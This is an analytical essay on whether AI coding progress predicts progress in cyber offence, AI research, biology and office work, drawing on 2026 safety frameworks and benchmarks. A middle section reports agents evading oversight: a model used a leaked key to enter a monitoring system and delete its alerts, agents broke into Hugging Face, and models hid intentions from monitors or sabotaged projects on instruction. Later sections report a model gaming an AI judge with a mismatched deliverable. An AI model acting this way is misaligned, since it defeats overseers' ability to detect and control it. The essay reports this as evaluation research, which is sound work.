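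In one of these scenarios, an agent must keep working over an unreliable connection, trying different channels and waiting to see which respond. This takes persistence more than knowledge of code. Someone watching only the coding test would have missed the change. OpenAI's forecasts were more accurate, probably because it was also watching its cyber scores.

The outside evidence for the rating was mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for cyber abilities, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking networks but slightly worse at vulnerability research. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios.

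In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI reported large advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity for its unreleased model Astra, and said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model, about seven months after the first High one. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

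OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. Experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised without offering any ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to try the public version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

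This is impressive, though two targets are not clearly "many". Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI seems to have worried more about underrating the model than overrating it. That is sensible for a safety rating, but it makes the date less useful as a record of when the ability arrived.

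OpenAI retired two tests that it had used for the High rating because models had saturated them. Astra then scored 100% on a newer test, ExploitBench, partly from memory. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

### Defenders use the same skill

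Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. In the program's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

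The count of ten thousand is Anthropic's, but outside security experts checked a sample of 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations publicly recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. It warns that the increase may reflect spending as much as skill, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Earlier models may therefore already have been nearly good enough at finding flaws, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

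Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs. Security experts once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but developers now routinely use them to find bugs first. The comparison is reasonable, but defenders have more to do than attackers. Someone has to write the patch and check that it breaks nothing, and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. Coding agents can speed up writing patches, but not necessarily reviewing them.

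### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

Safety frameworks also try to give warning of AI that can take over AI research. Each company defines the danger differently:

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI as useful as a capable mid-career research engineer |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent better than human research scientists or by generational improvements arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
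| Anthropic | AI that compresses two years of AI progress at its earlier pace into one |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at a similar cost |

OpenAI's definitions come from its April 2025 framework, Anthropic's from the policy it rewrote in 2026, and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 framework. OpenAI assesses GPT-6 Astra as still below High. Anthropic has found that it had not sustained a twofold acceleration.

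OpenAI's High level describes an ability, so the company can test for it before the model has had any effect. No one can confirm a doubling in the pace of progress until it has happened. Coding tests can warn of one in advance, but only as long as models still fail some of them.

OpenAI relied on two benchmarks to rule out the High level for GPT-5.3-Codex. In Monorepo-Bench, models had to reproduce changes that people had made to OpenAI's internal code, and hidden tests scored the results. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, models had to diagnose 20 problems, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor on either benchmark. Within months, models were nearing the maximum score on the first, and OpenAI found that some problems in the second could not be solved with the information provided.

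Saturation is a serious problem for a safety framework because companies use these tests to rule out danger. A model that can't fix a bug in a research program probably can't replace a research engineer, but a model that can fix it may still lack most of the engineer's other skills. Once every model scores well, the company can no longer use the tests to rule out the danger, and it can't use them to confirm the danger either.

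OpenAI introduced a new set of tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. They include writing kernels, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model with further training, competing in data-science contests, and debugging. In the debugging test, models look for 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI calls debugging a possible "early bellwether" of research ability, because it requires a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. Astra scored 78%, up from Sol's 68%, but OpenAI says this is still below its threshold for High. Astra has only about nine bugs left to find, so the debugging test may not stay useful much longer than the tests it replaced.

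Anthropic has had the same difficulty with public benchmarks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic now also relies on records of its own work, such as the staff polls and the R&D Automation Index. One record tracks how often Claude Code completes a task without correction. For the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged what counted as success.

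These records are closer to what the thresholds describe, because they come from real research. But outsiders can't repeat the measurements, and the evidence comes late, because Anthropic can only observe Claude speeding up its staff after they have come to depend on it.

### What agents can do and what they will do

Coding progress is an early sign of some abilities that matter only if an agent misbehaves. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage small machine-learning projects, for example by secretly making a model underperform. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human experts. It rarely deceived anyone without being told to.

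The same model gave an early sign of how agents might behave under pressure. In one of OpenAI's simulated attacks, the model set off so many alerts that the system blocked it. It then found a key in a log file that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, used the key to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and finished the task. Five months later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during another cyber evaluation.

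But more skilled models don't always behave worse. After that incident, OpenAI built a simulation with hard or impossible tasks and tempting security systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, whereas the more capable Astra never did. OpenAI had worked on this behavior in the meantime, and it cautions that a model that never fails its tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. It also found that Astra is better at hiding its intentions from monitors when told to, which makes good behavior in tests harder to interpret.

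### Why biology is different

OpenAI was already treating its models as High in biology when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was still below High in cyber. If coding skill gave early warning of every danger, cyber ratings should have risen before the others, but the two thresholds measure different things. In biology, High means giving meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat, and OpenAI tests for it mostly with questions about laboratory procedures, many of which a model can learn to answer by reading.

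Later results also show cyber and biological skill moving apart. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at most cyber tasks, but on several tests of biological design it barely improved:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
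| Rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, share of published performance reached | 69% | 83% |
| Predicting how changes to a protein affect its function (1 is perfect) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells assemble (1 is perfect) | 0.529 | 0.528 |

The third row comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Its task is largely programming, so I would expect coding skill to carry over. The last two rows test whether a model can predict the results of laboratory experiments, and better programming seems to help much less there. These are only a few tests, and the small gains could also mean that the tests measure biological ability poorly.

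Even good biological advice has to be carried out by hand. A hacker's program can do harm as soon as it runs, while a novice in a laboratory has to grow cells and notice when a sample looks wrong, skills that are difficult to learn from text. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with this in a randomized trial with 153 novices. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

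This trial is the most direct evidence available, but it is weaker than the percentages make it look, because they represent only about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI making novices much less likely to succeed or nearly three times as likely. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and there seems to be no published trial of this kind with 2026 models. It gives some reason to doubt that the mid-2025 models transformed what novices could do in a laboratory, but very little information about what a novice could do with Astra.

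## Whether progress in coding predicts progress in other work

Coding skill gave some early warning of cyber skill but seems to have been a poor guide to skill in biological design. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner raised two questions that help decide which case is more typical. Where besides mathematics and coding can a computer grade answers to hard problems? And how much will improvement in those graded fields spill over into other tasks?

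If computers can grade many other kinds of work, AI companies can train models on that work as they did with code, one field at a time. They won't need to if training on code also makes models much better at other work. People who see coding as a special case expect little of this spillover, while people who see it as a preview expect a lot.

On the first question, Toner, an AI policy researcher, also points out that a problem can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. Whether a certain chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that has to follow a list of constraints has no single correct answer, yet anyone can quickly check whether it meets them. Ease of checking is what matters for training, as in Wei's and Karpathy's criteria.

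### Whether scores rise together

If one underlying ability drives progress everywhere, models that do well on one test should do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this by comparing how about fifteen benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. For pairs of tests from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, it was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for pairs from the same category. (Epoch AI's note on methods gives the last two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

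Much of this agreement could come from the passage of time. A child's shoe size and vocabulary are correlated only because both grow with age. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on any two tests that cover both years will be correlated. Epoch AI warns about this effect and also cautions that many pairs of tests have only a few models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the fewest dimensions that can summarize models' benchmark scores. The largest dimension, on which every major benchmark has a positive weight, accounts for about half of the variance. Only one other dimension can be distinguished from noise, and only barely. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's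 Claude, and the lowest was GPT-5.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large shared dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all and the scores still rise together. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores.

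Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But tests of operating a computer also have high weights on this dimension, so the work on coding agents may have carried over to related tasks, or Anthropic may have trained for those tasks directly. The dimension is weak evidence either way, because it is barely distinguishable from noise and the analysis covers models up to late 2025 and fills in missing scores with estimates.

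### Similar growth at very different levels

Correlations show whether models improve together but not how fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares rates of improvement across domains by estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
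| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving system) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

AI progress in mathematics, the other field where work is easy to check automatically, kept pace with progress in software. On one set of contest problems, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

The time horizon for computer use grew about as fast as the one for coding, but from a much lower level. Suppose the coding horizon is 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon is 2 minutes, and both double every four months. A year later they are 800 and 16 minutes, so the coding horizon is still 50 times longer. A shared cause, such as larger models, could make both grow at the same rate while a separate obstacle keeps one field behind by a constant factor.

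One possible reason agents do badly at computer tasks is that they use the mouse clumsily. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, which Epoch AI says take people a median of about 112 seconds. Researchers found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of a sample of agents' failures on it. But agents did just as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

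METR calls the individual results noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, so METR estimated the times. For one set of mathematics problems, a researcher timed himself on 28 questions. OSWorld and WebArena were the only tests with very short horizons, so they provide little evidence about other fields where AI is weak. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still relies on METR's figures for computer use, although the comparison is now old.

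*Think Fast* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that growth rates are the same in every subject. It tested models on a wider range of subjects without letting them write out their reasoning. Their time horizon doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agents. The slower growth could come from the missing reasoning or from the different subjects. A breakdown by subject suggests that growth rates vary, though the data are noisy.

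### Office and freelance projects

Most of METR's benchmarks resemble exams or software tasks. Three newer benchmarks are closer to paid work outside programming. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare their designs:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real freelance projects, mostly with visual or audio results | 1,320 tasks that experts wrote, from 44 occupations | 480 tasks that experts wrote, in banking, consulting and corporate law |
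| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who grades | People, who compare the result with a professional's | People, who compare the result with a professional's | A language model with a list of required facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

The lowest score was on the longest tasks, but the highest was on GDPval, whose tasks take people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents. One likely reason for the higher score is that GDPval gives the model exactly the information it needs, while APEX-Agents mixes it with duplicate files and unrelated projects. The 74% on GDPval also includes the 14% of cases in which judges rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work equal to the professional's. They preferred the model's work in the other 60%.

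The Remote Labor Index has changed the most since February. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
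| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the official ranking. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8%. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, says the score doubles every three months. That matches the figures so far, but the score can't double twice more, because that would take it past 100%.

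The automation rate gives no partial credit. For example, one project was to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different stone. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models, but its prongs were too crude for the work to be acceptable. A second measure, an Elo score like those used in chess, reflects such improvements because graders judge which of two agents came closer to completing the project. This score was already rising steadily when the automation rate was near zero, so some of the jump to 41.3% may come from projects that earlier models had almost completed.

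Better test conditions also helped. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticizes the work before they submit it. The extra time and software can't account for all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only about 4%.

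These results depend partly on coding. The Center for AI Safety runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing. An agent can do much of the work of designing a ring by writing a program for the modeling software, so better coding may have raised the score directly.

Each of the three benchmarks leaves out much of what a job involves. The tasks come with complete instructions, and nobody changes the request halfway through. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, late 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the organization's standard for an employee.

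### When longer work isn't harder

The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for freelance work but couldn't, because agents succeeded about as often on projects that take people days as on those that take hours. Agents still fail at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but they need only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) found a similar pattern when workers rated AI's performance on thousands of labor-market tasks. Newer models improved on short and long tasks together, which is closer to a rising tide than a crashing wave. In a crashing wave, success depends strongly on task length, and models quickly go from failing to succeeding at tasks of a certain length. A rising tide would give workers more warning, since AI would gradually become more useful in most of their tasks.

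Growth in the time horizon is misleading when a task's length is only weakly related to whether models fail at it. On METR's software tasks, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a new model that cuts those odds by the same factor doubles the horizon. In a field where doubling the length multiplies the odds by only 1.1, an equal improvement would lengthen the horizon about 70-fold. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* reports a doubling time of under four months, but this doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at the work in that study than at coding.

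*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, concludes that human working time may not be the best measure of difficulty outside software, particularly for physical work. Where working time predicts little about difficulty, a success rate on a fixed set of tasks is easier to interpret than a time horizon.

### Calculating how far behind a field is

A forecaster can measure coding's lead over another field by comparing the dates when AI reached the same level of success in each. One such level is 50% success on tasks that take a human about two minutes. AI had passed this level in coding by March 2023, when GPT-4 had 50% success on tasks that take a human about four minutes. METR's figures imply that AI reached it in computer use around March 2025, about two years later.

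If both horizons double at the same steady rate, a formula gives the lag from their ratio:

$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{h_{\text{coding}}}{h_{\text{other}}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the doubling time. A 50-fold difference is about 5.6 doublings. At four months each, that is a lag of 23 months, close to METR's estimate of about two years. At the 196-day doubling time that METR (2026) found for the whole period since 2019, the lag is three years. If the lag stayed at two years, computer use would reach coding's early-2025 horizon of 100 minutes in about early 2027.

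Unequal tasks can distort the answer. If the average OSWorld task is really as hard as a software task four times as long, the true ratio is 12.5 and the lag falls by two doublings, or eight months. The choice of benchmark can matter even more:

| Other field | Level of success | When coding reached it | When the other field reached it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 50% on two-minute tasks | By March 2023 | About March 2025 | About 2 years |
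| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 40% of tasks | Between mid-2024 and February 2025, on SWE-bench Verified | By November 2026 | About 2 years |
| Office tasks (GDPval) | 50% on seven-hour tasks | Between August 2025 and February 2026, on METR's tasks | By February 2026 | At most 6 months, possibly none |

The freelance comparison sets small bug fixes, scored by automatic tests, against freelance projects that average 29 hours and are graded by people. Both differences exaggerate coding's lead. Test scores are 24 points higher than open-source maintainers' judgements, so a 40% success rate by the maintainers' standard corresponds to a test score of about 64%. Coding reached that score later, which makes the lag less than 21 months. Comparing the freelance projects with 29-hour coding tasks could shrink the lag to a few months, since METR's first measurement above 16 hours dates from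 May 2026.

In the GDPval comparison, office work may look level with coding partly because its grading is more lenient. A judge may prefer a well-presented document without finding every mistake in it, whereas code written for METR's software tasks has to work when a computer runs it. GDPval's tasks also come with everything the model needs.

A fairer comparison would use one benchmark with the same graders for every field. The Remote Labor Index includes some programming projects, and coding doesn't clearly lead there. Agents did best at audio, images, reports and finding data, while Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming projects still often fail. This may be because many freelance programming jobs produce something a client has to look at or play, such as a website or a game, so an agent can't rely on tests to find its mistakes. If so, coding leads elsewhere more because the work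 can be checked than because it is programming.

### Grading work that tests can't check

AI companies are trying to make more fields trainable by replacing tests with rubrics, or lists of requirements that a language model checks one at a time. Suppose the shop's owner wants a letter to the customer who paid twice. The rubric might give 3 points for promising to refund £36, 2 for explaining the mistake, 1 for using the right name and 1 for staying under 120 words. The reward is the share of points earned:

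$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each *w* is a requirement's weight, and *s* is 1 if the letter meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A letter that meets every requirement except the explanation scores 5/7, or 0.71. GRPO can use such scores just as it uses test results.

APEX-Agents grades models with rubrics made up of separate facts that another model can check. These rubrics suit questions such as whether a data breach exposed personal information. They are less useful for predicting whether a shop's letter will persuade a customer to stay.

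The other approach is to have a model judge the whole piece of work. Toner points out that people often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't draw can still tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Researchers have to test in each field whether models can judge work well enough.

The Center for AI Safety ran such a test. It built an agent that opens an AI's files for a freelance project alongside the freelancer's and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human graders had. They then used it to grade two newer models.

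| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in almost the right order, so it could track relative progress. But a developer who used its verdicts as rewards to train GPT-5.5 would mostly have rewarded bad work. Even if the judge had accepted every project that people accepted, people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it approved.

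An AI judge can share the weaknesses of the agents it grades, as one of GPT-5.5's projects shows. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model used to make it. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, untextured model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst.

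An imperfect critic can still be useful. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did better when they revised their work after another agent criticized it. Training against a flawed judge is riskier, as Alibaba found with its web-page judge.

### Evidence that skills carry over

Answering Toner's second question calls for a controlled experiment. A developer would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, give only one of them extra training on code, and compare their work in a field such as law, with lawyers as graders. Most of the evidence people cite comes from less controlled comparisons.

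Toner writes that researchers found surprising improvements on non-programming problems when they added more code to the pretraining text. She quotes a 2022 comparison by Liang and colleagues, in which models trained on code consistently beat text models at reasoning, even on problems written in ordinary language. The comparison used existing models that may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't show on its own that the code was responsible.

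The case for transfer from reinforcement learning relies more on an explanation of how transfer would happen. Toner suggests that practice on code and mathematics taught models to go back when they detect a mistake and to divide a problem into parts. Lambert's case for general agents relies on similar habits. But mistakes are harder to detect in work that produces no error messages.

OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, shows why products are hard to use as evidence. It was good at work outside code and mathematics, and OpenAI said it trained the tool with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose. Toner can't tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade such tasks at scale, or whether earlier training on code and mathematics had let the model learn browsing from a few examples. The first explanation would be progress on her first question,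 and the second on her other question.

GPT-5.3-Codex is a modest counterexample to the idea that progress in coding predicts progress in other work, because it improved at operating a computer but not at office tasks. Training on insecure code affected models' behavior well beyond code, but coding skill may not spread in the same way.

### Will other fields follow?

Some researchers expect the methods that worked for code to spread to most intellectual work. Toner quotes Nathan Lambert, who predicted in 2025 that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman at checkable tasks and much better at many that aren't checkable. She also quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which models become good enough at judging subjective work for companies to train on those judgements. On this view, the judge that overrated GPT-5.5 is a temporary problem, because a better model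 will also be a better judge. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* extrapolates past progress and estimates that by 2030 AI could do most of the tasks studied at a minimally acceptable quality 88–97% of the time.

Others expect AI to remain much better at some kinds of work than others. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* argues that digital agents succeed partly because software happens to meet four conditions, which other domains meet to varying degrees. Brand and Burnham expect AI systems that score highly on office benchmarks to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

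The two camps disagree less about the next few years than it may seem. In Epoch AI's contingent world, scores can keep rising in every field that companies pay to improve, so progress would look broad to anyone who looked only at those fields. The two camps' predictions differ for work that nobody has trained models to do. METR notes that existing benchmarks hardly test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

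Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the results still follow general capability. Outsiders don't know what a model has practised, though, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Companies spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which suggests that they don't expect enough spillover to do without them. But they might also buy these environments if their models needed only a little practice in each industry.

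Toner's guess is close to this last possibility. She expects companies to find automatic checks for only a small share of the remaining work, and expects models to learn much of the rest from hundreds or thousands of carefully chosen examples per field. She is unsure how broad a "field" would be. If one set of examples could teach a model to manage an online business, coding's lead over that work could disappear quickly. If developers needed separate sets for booking a flight, scheduling a meeting and preparing a daily briefing, each task would lag behind coding by a different amount, depending on when someone built the examples for it.
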